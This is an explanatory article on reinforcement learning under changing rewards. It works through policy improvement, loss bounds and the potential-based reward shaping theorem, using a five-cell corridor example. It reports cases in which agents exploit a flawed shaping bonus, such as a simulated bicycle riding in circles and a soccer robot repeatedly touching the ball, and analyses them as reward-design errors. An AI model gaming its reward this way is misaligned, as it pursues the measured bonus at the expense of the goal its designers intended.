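# Learned policies under changing rewards, from policy invariance to robots with changing users

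## Rewards, policies and what happens when the reward changes

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies learning by trial and error. A system, such as a program in a simulator or a robot in a kitchen, observes its situation, acts, and then receives a number called the reward. A learning algorithm adjusts the system's behaviour to increase the total reward over time. Training produces a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation. The designer writes the reward but not the policy, which is whatever behaviour the algorithm found to score well on that reward.

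A policy is therefore good or bad only relative to a reward, and rewards change. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a producer whose production line stays much the same while the prices of the goods vary. A household robot may pass to a new owner with different wishes. In both cases, the reward changes but the physical world works as before. One could train a new policy, keep the old one and accept some loss, or use the old one as a starting point. Choosing sensibly among these options requires a few definitions and two short proofs.

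### States, values and advantages

Researchers usually model such problems as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the dynamics, a reward function and a discount factor. A state describes the situation at one moment. The dynamics are the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to another, and the reward function assigns a number to each such step. "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, so if it matters whether the robot has already picked up a cup, the state has to include that fact. Barreto and colleagues use the word "task" for one particular reward function with the other parts held fixed, so a new reward means a new task in the same environment.

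The discount factor, γ, is a number from 0 up to but not including 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The first reward counts in full, the second is multiplied by γ, the third by γ², and so on. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 on the second step and 0.81 on the third. Discounting also keeps the total finite when the process never stops. For example, a reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9.

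The value of a state under a policy π, written V^π(s), is the expected discounted total of reward for a system that starts in state s and follows π. The Q-value, Q^π(s, a), is the same total for a system that first takes action a, whatever π prescribes, and follows π from then on:

Q^π(s, a) = expected reward for taking a in s + γ × expected value V^π of the next state.

The advantage of an action is its Q-value minus the value of the state, Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s). A positive advantage means that taking the action once and then following the policy gives a higher expected return than following the policy throughout. The advantage averages to zero over the policy's own choices of action, as the lecture slides *The Goal* note beside the definition. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state. Every process with finitely many states and actions has at least one optimal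 policy and may have several.

In this example, a corridor has five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. A robot starts in cell 3 and can move one cell left or right on each step, and its moves always succeed. A cup stands in cell 1 and a book lies in cell 5. An episode, or one run of the task, ends when the robot reaches either of these cells. User A wants the cup and user B wants the book. Each user's reward is 1 for the step into the cell that holds the object they want and 0 for every other step. The discount factor is 0.9.

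The best policy for A is to go left in every cell. From the start, the first step brings a reward of 0 and the second a reward of 1, discounted once, so the policy is worth 0.9 to A. It is worth 1 from cell 2 and 0.81 from cell 4. Taking a single step right from cell 3 and then following the usual policy has a Q-value of 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, so its advantage is 0.729 − 0.9 = −0.171. The same policy is worth 0 to B from every cell, because the robot never reaches the book.

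### The policy improvement theorem

Suppose we know the Q-values of a policy π exactly and find that, in some states, another action has a higher Q-value than the one π prescribes. In any of those states, taking that action once and then following π must be better than following π throughout. It is less obvious that a policy that takes the new action every time, in many states, is also better than π, because each Q-value is defined for a single change of action with π followed afterwards.

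The policy improvement theorem, which Barreto and colleagues credit to Richard Bellman's *Dynamic Programming* of 1957, removes the doubt. Let π and π′ be two policies such that, in every state s,

Q^π(s, π′(s)) ≥ V^π(s).

Then V^π′(s) ≥ V^π(s) in every state, and wherever the first inequality is strict, so is the second. For the proof, let r₁, r₂, … and s₁, s₂, … be the rewards and states that a system meets when it follows π′ from s, and let E stand for the expected value. Apply the assumption again and again, each time to the next state along the way:

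V^π(s) ≤ E[r₁ + γV^π(s₁)]
≤ E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²V^π(s₂)]
≤ E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³V^π(s₃)], and so on.

The first line is the value of following π′ for one step and π afterwards. The second line uses π′ for two steps and the third for three, and each line is at least as large as the one before. Because γ is below 1, the leftover term shrinks to zero as the number of steps grows, leaving the discounted reward of following π′ forever, which is V^π′(s).

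*The Goal* calls the condition local and the conclusion global, because one checks the condition in each state separately and the value then rises or stays the same in every state. A "greedy" policy, which takes an action with the highest Q-value in each state, always meets the condition. If the greedy policy is no better than π in any state, both are optimal. Since a finite process has only finitely many deterministic policies, repeated evaluation and improvement must end at an optimal one.

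Advantages also give the size of the gain. If both policies start in the same state, the new policy's expected total exceeds the old one's by the discounted sum of the old policy's advantages along the steps the new policy takes. *Reusing Past Samples in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) starts from a version of this identity to derive a lower bound on improvement for proximal policy optimization, a popular method that changes a policy in small steps.

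### Improvement under a new reward

The proof holds for any reward function, provided the reward stays fixed throughout. Values, Q-values and advantages all change when the reward does. Under the always-left policy, stepping right from cell 4 of the corridor has an advantage of −0.81 for A and +1 for B. Someone who adapts the robot to B must therefore re-evaluate the old policy under B's reward before improving it. If they used the numbers stored for A instead, the robot would keep walking to the cup.

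We can improve the always-left policy for B by changing an action only where another has a strictly higher Q-value. At first, all the values are 0. Only the step right from cell 4, which reaches the book, has a positive Q-value, so the first round changes the action in cell 4 alone. Cell 4 now has a value of 1, so stepping right from cell 3 has a Q-value of 0.9, compared with 0 for stepping left, and the second round changes the action in cell 3. The third round changes the action in cell 2, where the Q-values are 0.81 for right and 0 for left. After a fourth evaluation, there is nothing more to change.

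| Policy | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Worth to B from the start | Worth to A from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | left | left | left | 0 | 0.9 |
| After round 1 | left | left | right | 0 | 0.9 |
| After round 2 | left | right | right | 0.9 | 0 |
| After round 3 | right | right | right | 0.9 | 0 |

The policy is now completely reversed, and the effect of the book's reward has spread backwards through the corridor by one cell per round. A different tie-breaking rule could reverse the policy faster. In the first round both actions in cells 2 and 3 have a Q-value of 0, so a rule that favoured the right would reverse all three cells at once. The advantage identity gives the same total gain. Along the new route, the old policy's advantages are 0 in cell 3 and 1 in cell 4, so their discounted sum is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

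The theorem guarantees only that each new policy will be no worse for B than the one before. After round 1, the robot still starts in cell 3, walks left and brings B nothing, because the policy has improved only in a cell that the robot never enters. This satisfies the theorem because the old policy was worth 0 to B, and any behaviour would have been at least as good. In general, the guaranteed minimum is the old policy's worth under the new reward, which can be high if the new user wants nearly what the last one wanted. The theorem also doesn't protect A, whose 0.9 disappears in round 2.

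Reaching the optimum at the end of the rounds also requires exact Q-values. The corridor's dynamics are known, so its Q-values can be computed exactly. A robot that had to learn them by following its old policy from cell 3 would never visit cell 4, so it would never discover the reward at the right-hand end. It would have to try actions that its old policy would not choose. If the estimated Q-values are off by at most η, the improved policy can fall short of the old one by as much as 2η/(1 − γ), a standard bound that Barreto and colleagues carry over into their own results. At γ = 0.9, this is twenty times η.

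### How much an old policy can lose

Sometimes nobody wants to do any of this work, so it helps to know how much value keeping the old policy would lose. This loss is the best achievable value under the new reward minus the old policy's value under it. If two reward functions differ by at most ε for every state and action, and the dynamics are the same, then a policy that is optimal for one loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) under the other.

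To derive it, write V_A(π) for the value of a policy π under A's reward from some fixed state, V_B(π) for its value under B's, and π_A and π_B for the two optimal policies. Any single policy produces the same sequences of states under both rewards, since the dynamics do not change. Its two values can differ by at most ε on the first step, γε on the second, and so on, which adds up to ε/(1 − γ). Hence

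V_B(π_B) ≤ V_A(π_B) + ε/(1 − γ)
≤ V_A(π_A) + ε/(1 − γ)
≤ V_B(π_A) + 2ε/(1 − γ).

The middle step uses the fact that π_A is the best policy for A. The other two steps replace one reward with the other, and each adds ε/(1 − γ) to the bound. Barreto and colleagues prove the same bound for Q-values slightly differently, using the gap between the two optimal value functions.

In the corridor, ε is 1 because the step into cell 1 is worth 1 to A and 0 to B. The bound is therefore 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, while the true loss is 0.9. Both users' rewards always lie between 0 and 1. With rewards in that range and this discount factor, no policy in any environment could lose more than 10, so the bound of 20 adds no information.

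The bound is nevertheless the best of its kind, because a machine with one state and two buttons that runs for ever can reach it. For the first user both buttons give a reward of 0, so every policy is optimal, including always pressing the left button. For the second user the left button gives −1 and the right one +1. The rewards differ by exactly 1 everywhere, and always pressing left is now worth −10 while the best policy is worth +10, a loss of the full 20. The formula has to cover this machine, where the two users disagree on every step, as well as the corridor, where they disagree only on the last step.

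A tighter estimate has to account for where the policies go. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) gives such a bound, using the transitions that the two optimal policies produce at each time step. Applying the idea to the corridor replaces each ε/(1 − γ) in the derivation with the discounted disagreement along one route, which is 0.9 for both the walk to the cup and the walk to the book. The bound falls from 20 to 1.8, which is twice the true value but of the right order of magnitude. However, this requires knowing the best route for the new user, or at least something about it, and a newly arrived user has not yet supplied that information.

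The simple bound is useful for small changes. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, it guarantees a loss of at most 0.2. That may be acceptable if good policies have a value of 10, but the guarantee is useless if their value is only 0.2. From cell 3 of the corridor, no policy can lose B more than 0.9, so the bound is informative there only when ε is below 0.045. Longer horizons weaken it further, and at γ = 0.99 the same ε allows a loss of 2.

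One can also measure a change in reward by how many entries change, regardless of how much each one changes. Maity, Modak and Toso (2026), in *Adaptive Memory for Online Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Model Changes*, study a learner whose environment changes from one period of use to the next, with a limit on the fraction of reward and transition entries that may differ. Changing only a few entries can still alter the best policy. In the corridor, only two of the six cell-action pairs have different rewards for A and B (left from cell 2 and right from cell 4), yet the best action reverses in all three cells.

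The old policy is then useless, but most of the old data are still valid. Maity and colleagues propose an algorithm that decides separately for each state and action how much old data to reuse. It starts with the observations from the current period and adds those from earlier periods, most recent first, for as long as a single average reward is statistically compatible with all of them. It treats transitions the same way, then computes an optimal policy for the resulting model. In the corridor, it would eventually discard the old rewards for the two changed entries and keep the other four. If the number of states times the fraction of changed entries is at most 2, the long-run average loss is of the order of √(fraction changed / observations per period), apart from logarithmic factors. The guarantee assumes that the learner knows when each period begins and receives independent samples covering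 every state and action. A robot that learns while moving around does not collect such data, so the result is better evidence of how useful old data could be than of how well a robot would perform.

### Three kinds of change

The size of a change in the reward is evidently a poor predictor of its effect on the policy. It is more useful to know whether the change is to the weights on things the system already measures, to the goal itself, or only to the description of the task.

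Many rewards are weighted sums of measured quantities, called features, and the change from A to B is a change in the weights. The corridor needs only two features, cups delivered and books delivered. A's weights are 1 and 0, and B's are 0 and 1. Barreto and colleagues compare such changes to the way water and food become more or less desirable to an animal as it grows thirsty or hungry. Other users fall between A and B. Someone who gives the cup a weight of 0.6 and the book 0.4 needs no new policy, because even from cell 4, right beside the book, the distant cup is worth 0.81 × 0.6 = 0.486, more than the book's 0.4. As the book's weight rises, the best action changes first in cell 4, when the book's weight exceeds 0.81 times the cup's, then in cell 3, when it exceeds the cup's, and last in cell 2, when it exceeds about 1.23 times the cup's.

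A third user, C, cares for neither object and wants the robot to sweep cell 4, with a reward of 1 each time it enters. No weights on cups and books add up to this reward, so it is a new goal for this robot. The best policy is to go back and forth between cells 3 and 4 forever, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.26. A's policy is worth 0 to C, and B's is worth 1 because it enters cell 4 once on the way to the book. The robot can still use its knowledge of the dynamics, that is, where each step leads. Whether a reward counts as a new goal or only as new weights depends on the list of features. As Barreto and colleagues observe, any reward fits the weighted-sum form if the reward itself is allowed as a feature. If the designer had included visits to cell 4 as a feature from the start, C's reward would have required only new weights.

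The third possibility is that the new reward describes the same task with different numbers, leaving the optimal policies unchanged. If the robot gets a reward of 2 for A's cup instead of 1, every value doubles, every comparison between policies comes out the same, and the loss is 0. The general bound is again 20, because it depends only on the difference between the numbers. Potential-based shaping, which adds extra rewards to speed up learning, also belongs in this category. Klassen (2016) describes the general problem in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell. The problem is to determine when a policy that is optimal after a second function is added to the reward is also optimal for the original reward, given the same states, actions, dynamics and discount factor.

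Adding the same bonus to every step leaves the optimal policy unchanged in a process that never ends, as doubling the reward does, because a bonus of c raises every value by c/(1 − γ). In the corridor, however, the process ends when the robot delivers something, and the bonus ends with it. Under A's reward, any bonus above one ninth per step therefore makes pacing between cells 2 and 3 forever worth more than fetching the cup. At a bonus of 0.5, pacing is worth 5 and fetching the cup is worth 1.85.

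## The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm saw a similar result at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen when they trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a distant goal (*Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, 1998). In their first experiments, they gave the program a bonus for driving towards the goal, and it rode in circles around its starting point.

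As Randløv and Alstrøm point out in their introduction, the program had to keep the bicycle upright and reach a destination at the same time. Balancing is hard enough to need its own training method, and how the program learned to balance helps explain why anyone wanted a bonus for heading toward the destination.

### Learning to stay upright

Randløv describes the balancing task in a later paper that reuses the bicycle, *Learning Macro-Actions in Reinforcement Learning*. At each time step the program receives five readings: the angle and angular velocity of the handlebars, and the angle, angular velocity and angular acceleration of the bicycle's lean. It then chooses one of nine combinations of a twisting force on the handlebars and a sideways shift of the centre of mass. The reward is −1 if the bicycle has fallen and 0 otherwise, so the program gets no guidance on how to ride and no positive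 reward for riding well.

The learning algorithm was Sarsa(λ). Its name lists the items that go into each adjustment: a state s, an action a, a reward r, the next state s′ and the next action a′. The algorithm keeps an estimate of the Q-value of every state and action, and after each step it calculates

r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

This is how much better or worse the step turned out than the old estimate. The algorithm moves Q(s, a) part of the way towards the new figure, and the program tends to choose actions with higher estimates. Since a′ is the action the program actually takes next, the estimates describe the policy in use, including its current mistakes.

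A bicycle usually falls because of something the rider did a moment earlier. After every step, Sarsa(λ) also adjusts its estimates for earlier states and actions. The adjustment is multiplied by γλ for each step back in time, where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how far back the adjustments reach. Randløv used a γ of 0.99 and a λ of 0.95, so an action taken ten steps before a fall gets about 54% of the adjustment that the last action gets.

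This was enough to learn balancing, though slowly. Randløv (1998) plots the routes from one training run in a popular article in Danish, *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"). In the first 151 attempts, the longest ride was 7 metres. Later in the run, the bicycle stayed up for 30 to 40 metres at a time. Training stopped when the program could balance for 1,000 seconds, or about 2.8 kilometres, which took around 500 falls on average. The simulated bicycle had a vertical front fork, which simplified the equations but, according to Randløv, made riding harder.

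### A bonus for driving towards the goal

The goal in the second half of the task was 1,000 metres from the start. A program that still falls within 7 metres will never reach it by luck, and even one with perfect balance could wander for a very long time before finding it. Until the program has reached the goal at least once, a reward for arriving gives it no information about which direction to ride.

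Animal trainers' standard answer to this problem is called shaping. Parr (2024) gives the example of a dog learning to fetch slippers in a set of lecture slides, *Shaping*. The trainer first rewards the dog for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up, and finally for bringing them. Randløv and Alstrøm borrowed the idea and rewarded their program for driving towards the goal, but did not punish it for driving away.

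The program drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Their paper, as quoted by Klassen, gives the reason: "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function."

The bicycle could keep earning bonuses by riding in circles, because it was not penalised for moving away from the goal. If the bonus was proportional to the progress made toward the goal, and the goal was far enough away for its direction to stay roughly constant, a circle with a radius of 50 metres would earn a bonus for 100 metres of progress on every lap. The bicycle would make that progress during one half of the lap and lose it during the other half without a penalty. At 2.8 metres per second, the speed in the balancing test, each lap would take a little under two minutes. Ten laps would earn as much bonus as riding the whole kilometre to the goal, and the rider could keep circling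 to earn more.

This does not prove that circling was the best policy under the altered reward. A bicycle that heads straight for the goal gains ground about three times as fast as one that circles. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, as in the balancing task, a reward 500 steps away is discounted to less than 1% of its value, so gaining ground faster early on would matter far more than continuing to collect reward on later laps. A program that could ride straight without falling might therefore have collected more reward by doing so, but perhaps this one could not yet do it safely. Parr notes that going in circles can be optimal if turning towards the goal involves a risk, as it may well for a program that has only just learned to balance.

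Parr's version of the story differs from the original in which reward caused the circling. In his slides, the designer adds a reward for balancing, and the accumulated balancing rewards outweigh the reward for reaching the goal. This can happen, and it is the same failure as in the corridor, where a bonus for every step made pacing worth more than fetching the cup. But Randløv and Alstrøm clearly state that the circling came from the reward for driving towards the goal, and in their balancing task an upright bicycle earned nothing.

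Their diagnosis also implies the correction, which is to penalise the bicycle for driving away. If it loses as much reward for each metre of retreat as it gains for each metre of approach, a full lap yields no net reward. The project eventually succeeded. Weyrer, Manzl and colleagues (2024), in *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model using a Reinforcement Learning Approach*, credit the 1998 paper with showing that reinforcement learning can keep a bicycle model upright and steer it to a target 1,000 metres away. They describe two neural networks, one for balance and one for steering towards the target. This split makes some sense, because a rider about to fall has to forget about the goal for a moment. Randløv makes this point in the later paper and suggests that information about the goal might even distract the program in an emergency.

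### A loop that pays

Klassen reduces the problem to a row of four positions with a goal at the right-hand end. Each step between neighbouring positions, in either direction, gives a reward of −1, and the final step into the goal gives 100. Rewards are not discounted. Starting from the left-hand end, the best policy is to ride straight to the goal, for a total reward of −3 + 100 = 97.

Suppose the designer adds 3 to the reward for each step forward along the row, to help the program learn this faster. A step forward now gives +2, and a step back still gives -1. One step forward and one back therefore gives a total of +1 and leaves the bicycle where it was.

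| Route from the left-hand end | Total under the intended reward | Total with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 |
| 10 round trips, then the goal | 77 | 116 |
| 100 round trips, then the goal | −103 | 206 |
| Round trips for ever | falls without limit | rises without limit |

The bonus reverses the ranking of the routes. Riding straight to the goal is the best of the four under the intended reward, but the bonus makes it the worst once the endless rider has completed 107 round trips. The reward of 100 for arriving doesn't change this, because the rider can always earn a little more before collecting it.

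When there is no discounting, Klassen's definitions assume that every policy eventually reaches an end, so a stricter version of the example would include a small chance that the bicycle rolls into the goal by accident. The program would still do best by avoiding the goal for as long as possible, because each round trip before the accident would add 1 to the total.

A program that learns to go back and forth here has made no mistake, and its Q-values may be exactly right. Policy improvement raises the total under whichever reward the program trains on, and with this bonus every lap adds to the total. The resulting policy is right for the altered reward, but it loses 1 on every step under the intended one, so it is the wrong policy for the designer's goal. Longer training or a better algorithm would only make the program pace more reliably, because the error is in the reward the designer wrote.

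The same error turned up in robot soccer. Ng, Harada and Russell wrote their 1999 paper partly to explain some well-known "bugs" in shaping, including one in a soccer robot that received extra reward for touching the ball. The bonus seemed sensible because a team has to have the ball before it can score. But as Parr describes it, the robot "vibrates" beside the ball, repeatedly touching it and moving off, and never tries to score. If a touch were worth a hundredth of a goal, a robot that managed two touches a second would earn the equivalent of a goal every 50 seconds, without having to beat defenders or risk missing.

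### Why a smaller bonus is an unreliable cure

The natural response is to make the bonus smaller, and in Klassen's row this works. The step penalties for a round trip add up to 2, so pacing loses reward whenever the bonus is below 2. A designer who knows the penalty per step can work this out in advance.

The bicycle had no such per-step penalty, at least in the balancing task, where every step without a fall had a reward of 0. If there is no discounting and nothing offsets the bonus, each loop adds to the total reward, however small the bonus is. Cutting the bonus to a tenth only means the rider needs ten times as many laps to collect the same amount.

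Discounting does set a limit, because a rider who keeps circling has to wait longer for the reward at the goal. The trouble is that the limit depends on everything else in the problem. Take Klassen's row again, with the bonus of 3, and put the bicycle in the last position before the goal. Finishing at once is worth 100. Going back one position, coming forward again and then finishing is worth

−1 + 2γ + 100γ².

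At γ = 0.99 this comes to 98.99, so finishing is better. At γ = 0.999 it comes to 100.80, so turning back is better, and when the bicycle returns to the same position it faces the same choice and turns back again. With the bonus and the goal unchanged, making the learner slightly more patient is enough to keep it from ever finishing.

A change in the goal's value can do the same. If the reward for arriving is 10 instead of 100, then at γ = 0.99 finishing at once is worth 10 and the detour is worth 10.78. A bonus that was safe with a reward of 100 now keeps the bicycle from ever arriving. Someone who had carefully tuned the bonus for one user would have to retune it for a user who cared less about the goal, and might not realise this was necessary.

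The safe range can also be too narrow to help much. Suppose user A's robot in the corridor gets a bonus for every step towards the cup, including the last one. At γ = 0.9, pacing between cells 2 and 3 becomes better than fetching the cup once the bonus exceeds about 0.27, so the designer has a wide range to choose from. At γ = 0.99 the limit is about 0.02, or one fiftieth of the value of the cup. Errors in the robot's early Q-values can easily hide a bonus that small, and that is when the robot most needs the help.

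All these calculations require knowing which loop yields the most reward. That is obvious in a row of cells, but a bicycle can ride circles of any size, figures of eight, or zigzags that approach the goal quickly and retreat slowly. A designer who had anticipated all of these paths would have written a different reward. Parr accepts that careful scaling of the rewards could solve the problem in principle but calls it "tricky in practice", which seems fair.

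Dog trainers avoid much of this difficulty by changing the reward as the dog improves. Once the dog picks up the slippers, the trainer stops rewarding it for walking into the closet, so it has no reason to keep walking in and out. A designer could withdraw the bicycle's bonus in the same way, but would have to watch the training and judge when to do it. Parr doubts that such constant adjustment is practical for robots and algorithms.

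Designers still make mistakes of this general kind. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues drew up eight simple checks for flaws in a reward function, applied them to published work on self-driving cars, and found flaws in almost all of it. Not all of these flaws were loops, so the result does not show how common the bicycle's problem is, but it suggests that experienced researchers cannot rely on inspection to get a reward right.

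The bonus is sometimes unnecessary. Weyrer and colleagues cite two papers from about twenty years after the original experiment in which a single program learned to ride to the target without shaping. Both used a more advanced algorithm on largely the same bicycle model. When a task does need the bonus, Klassen's fix is to keep the 3 for each step forward and subtract 3 for each step back. This is a special case of the potential-based shaping in the 1999 theorem. The total reward for a round trip is then −2, the same as without the bonus.

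## The 1999 theorem on rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Subtracting 3 for each step back works because it turns the bonus into a difference between two numbers, one for each position. Klassen gives the four positions in the row the numbers 0, 3, 6 and 9, and on every step the rider receives the change in the number. Researchers call a function that assigns such a number to every state a potential, written Φ. The name comes from physics, where the potential energy a climber gains depends only on the heights of the start and the summit, whatever path the climber takes. For a step from state s to state s′, the potential-based shaping reward is

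F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The action a matters only through the state it leads to.

Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding such an F to any reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. This holds for any dynamics and any potential, even a badly chosen one. Conversely, they proved that if an added reward does not have this form, there are dynamics and a base reward for which it makes a suboptimal policy look best. A designer who wants a guarantee without knowing anything about the environment must therefore use a potential. The designer can also safely multiply the whole reward by a positive number, as with the doubled reward for A's cup, and combine this with shaping. More changes are safe when the dynamics are known, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) characterises the full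 set.

### Why a potential changes no decision

The proof in Klassen's slides starts from the Bellman equation for the optimal Q-values, written Q*, which assumes that the robot takes the best action in the next state and from then on:

Q*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q*(s′, a′)],

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add γΦ(s′) inside the expectation and take it away again:

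Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

The first three terms in the brackets are the shaped reward, R + F, so the equation is the Bellman equation of the shaped task with Q* − Φ as the Q-values. With bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1, a Bellman equation has only one solution, so the optimal Q-values of the shaped task are Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the Q-value of every action in state s, so the same action is still best.

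One can also add up the shaping rewards along a route. Every potential between the first and the last appears twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so nearly everything cancels. After T steps the discounted total is

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the process never ends and the potential is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero. The total extra reward is then −Φ(s₀) for every route from s₀.

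This second argument covers suboptimal policies as well as optimal ones. Shaping lowers the value of every policy at state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so it preserves the entire ranking of policies. A policy that falls short of the best by 0.05 under the shaped reward also falls short by exactly 0.05 under the original one. This matters in practice because training seldom reaches the exact optimum, so a guarantee for optimal policies alone would seldom apply to the policies it produces.

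Shaping does not change the advantages, because the Q-value and the value of the state both fall by Φ(s), which cancels in their difference. This holds even for a misleading potential, such as one that is 0, 5 and 20 in cells 2, 3 and 4 of the corridor and 0 in the two end cells. User A's robot then earns a shaping reward of 0.9 × 20 − 5 = 13 for stepping right from cell 3, away from the cup. If it goes back to its usual always-left policy, later shaping penalties outweigh that gain. Under that policy, the value of cell 4 is 0.81 − 20 = −19.19, so the Q-value of stepping right from cell 3 is 13 − 0.9 × 19.19 = −4.271. The value of cell 3 is 0.9 − 5 = −4.1, so the advantage is −0.171, the same as before shaping.

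With exact values, policy improvement therefore picks the same actions in every round, with or without a potential. The corridor robot needed three rounds to change from A's policy to B's, and no potential could have reduced that number. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, makes a similar point about R-max, an algorithm that builds a model of its environment and repeatedly computes the best policy for that model. Even a very informative potential has no effect on R-max in states that are already known. Shaping can help only earlier, while a learner's estimates are still wrong or part of the environment is unexplored.

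The loop from the bicycle's row shows the cancellation. The rider is again in the last position before the goal, with γ = 0.999. The four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal has a potential of 0.

| Reward | Finish at once | One step back, then finish | Advantage of finishing at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended reward | 100 | 97.80 | 2.20 |
| With 3 for each step forward | 100 | 100.80 | −0.80 |
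| With the potential | 91 | 88.80 | 2.20 |

The potential lowers both totals by 9, which is the potential of the position the rider starts from, and the gap of 2.20 returns.

Without discounting, a loop earns no shaping reward. People often explain the theorem this way, and Parr uses it as the intuition for the undiscounted case. With discounting, a loop of L steps that starts and ends in s earns (γ^L − 1)Φ(s), which is slightly negative for a positive potential and slightly positive for a negative one. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the correct claim, that no loop is profitable relative to the original objective. A robot that returns to s still has −Φ(s) of shaping reward to come from the rest of its route, but L steps later. The delay changes the discounted value of that amount by exactly enough to offset what the loop earned.

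### Why no other bonus is always safe

*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) gives a short proof of the converse, in a more general form than the original. Suppose that adding a reward F never changes the set of optimal policies, whatever the base reward and the dynamics. If the base reward is 0 everywhere, all policies are equally good, so they must still be equally good when F is the only reward.

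So F cannot depend on the action. If two actions could lead from s to the same s′ and one gave a larger reward, we could choose dynamics in which both lead there with certainty. Taking the action with the smaller reward would then be suboptimal, although every policy is supposed to be optimal.

The same reasoning applies to whole routes. If two endless routes from s had different discounted totals of F, we could choose dynamics in which the robot can follow either of them with certainty, and following the poorer one would be a mistake. Each state therefore has a single number, the discounted total of F on any route from there. Call this number −Φ(s). The total from s is the reward for the first step plus γ times the total from s′, so

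−Φ(s) = F(s, a, s′) − γΦ(s′),

and moving a term across gives F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The harmless reward was a potential-based one all along.

In the 1999 version, the designer knows nothing about the dynamics, so any state might follow any other. Someone who builds a household robot knows more, for instance that the robot cannot jump from one room to another. Jenner and colleagues show that potentials are often still the only safe additions, even when such knowledge rules out many environments. This holds as long as, wherever two different next states are possible, the designer cannot rule out that different actions lead to them. A grid with walls in unknown places meets this condition.

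The converse still allows other bonuses to leave the best policy unchanged in some environments. With a bonus of 0.2 for each step towards the cup, the corridor robot still fetches it for user A, but for a user who values the cup at 0.5, the same bonus keeps the robot pacing forever. A potential doesn't need retuning for each user, because the theorem holds for every base reward. A potential that draws the robot towards the cup might slow its learning for B, but it cannot make fetching the cup the best policy for B.

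According to Grześ, a designer who knew the transition probabilities exactly could add a reward that does not come from a potential without changing the best policy of a never-ending process. The added reward would only need to have the same expected value for every state and action. It would do little to guide learning, though, because on average it would not distinguish one action from another.

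### What happens at the end of an episode

Both proofs need care when an episode can end. If it ends in state s_T, the total shaping reward is γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The first term no longer shrinks to zero, and it depends on where and when the episode ends, which the robot can influence.

Grześ gives an example with two possible endings. From the starting state, one action leads to a goal with a reward of 0 and the other to a goal with a reward of 100. The potential is 1,000 at the worthless goal, 10 at the valuable one, and 0 at the starting state. With shaping, the reward is 1,000γ for the first action and 100 + 10γ for the second, so the robot picks the worthless goal for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1.

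The fix is to set the potential to zero in every terminal state. All routes from s₀ then receive −Φ(s₀), as in a process that never ends. Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the last step, but this fails because the states just before the two goals can also have unequal potentials. Without discounting, the terminal states may all share some other constant, since it adds the same amount to every route, so the goal in Klassen's undiscounted row can have a potential of 9 without harm. With discounting, a shared constant counts for more the sooner the episode ends, so only zero is safe in general.

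The rule also explains why a bonus for every step kept A's robot pacing in the corridor. Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that a constant bonus c is the shaping reward of a constant potential, Φ = −c/(1 − γ). For a bonus of 0.5 at γ = 0.9, the potential is −5, and each ordinary step gives 0.9 × (−5) + 5 = 0.5. But if the terminal potential is 0, the last step gives 5, which is the discounted total the robot would have earned by collecting 0.5 forever. From cell 3, pacing forever and fetching the cup then both earn 5 in shaping rewards, so the reward for the cup makes fetching it the better choice. The plain bonus left out this larger reward on the last step.

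The switch from user A to user B in the corridor is a change of the same kind. B's reward is 1 lower than A's for the step into cell 1, 1 higher for the step into cell 5, and the same for every other step. A potential of −1.11 in cell 1, +1.11 in cell 5 and 0 in cells 2, 3 and 4 produces these differences, since 0.9 × 1.11 is approximately 1. So B's reward is A's reward plus a potential-based shaping reward, except that the potentials in the terminal cells, 1 and 5, break the rule.

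No other potential avoids the problem. Moving between cells 2 and 3 earns no extra reward in either direction, so Φ(2) = γΦ(3) and Φ(3) = γΦ(2), which is possible only if both are 0. Then Φ(4) must also be 0, and the whole difference has to come from the terminal potentials.

The shaping formula reverses the best policy here because the episode ends. If the episode never ended and the robot stayed in cell 1 with the cup, its shaping reward for each further step would be 0.9 × (−1.11) + 1.11 = 0.11. Discounted back to the moment of arrival, these rewards add up to 1, which cancels the penalty of 1 for entering the cell. In cell 5, the robot would get a shaping reward of −0.11 per step, which would cancel its bonus for entering. A's policy would therefore remain optimal. Ending the episode removes these later rewards but leaves the penalty and the bonus in place.

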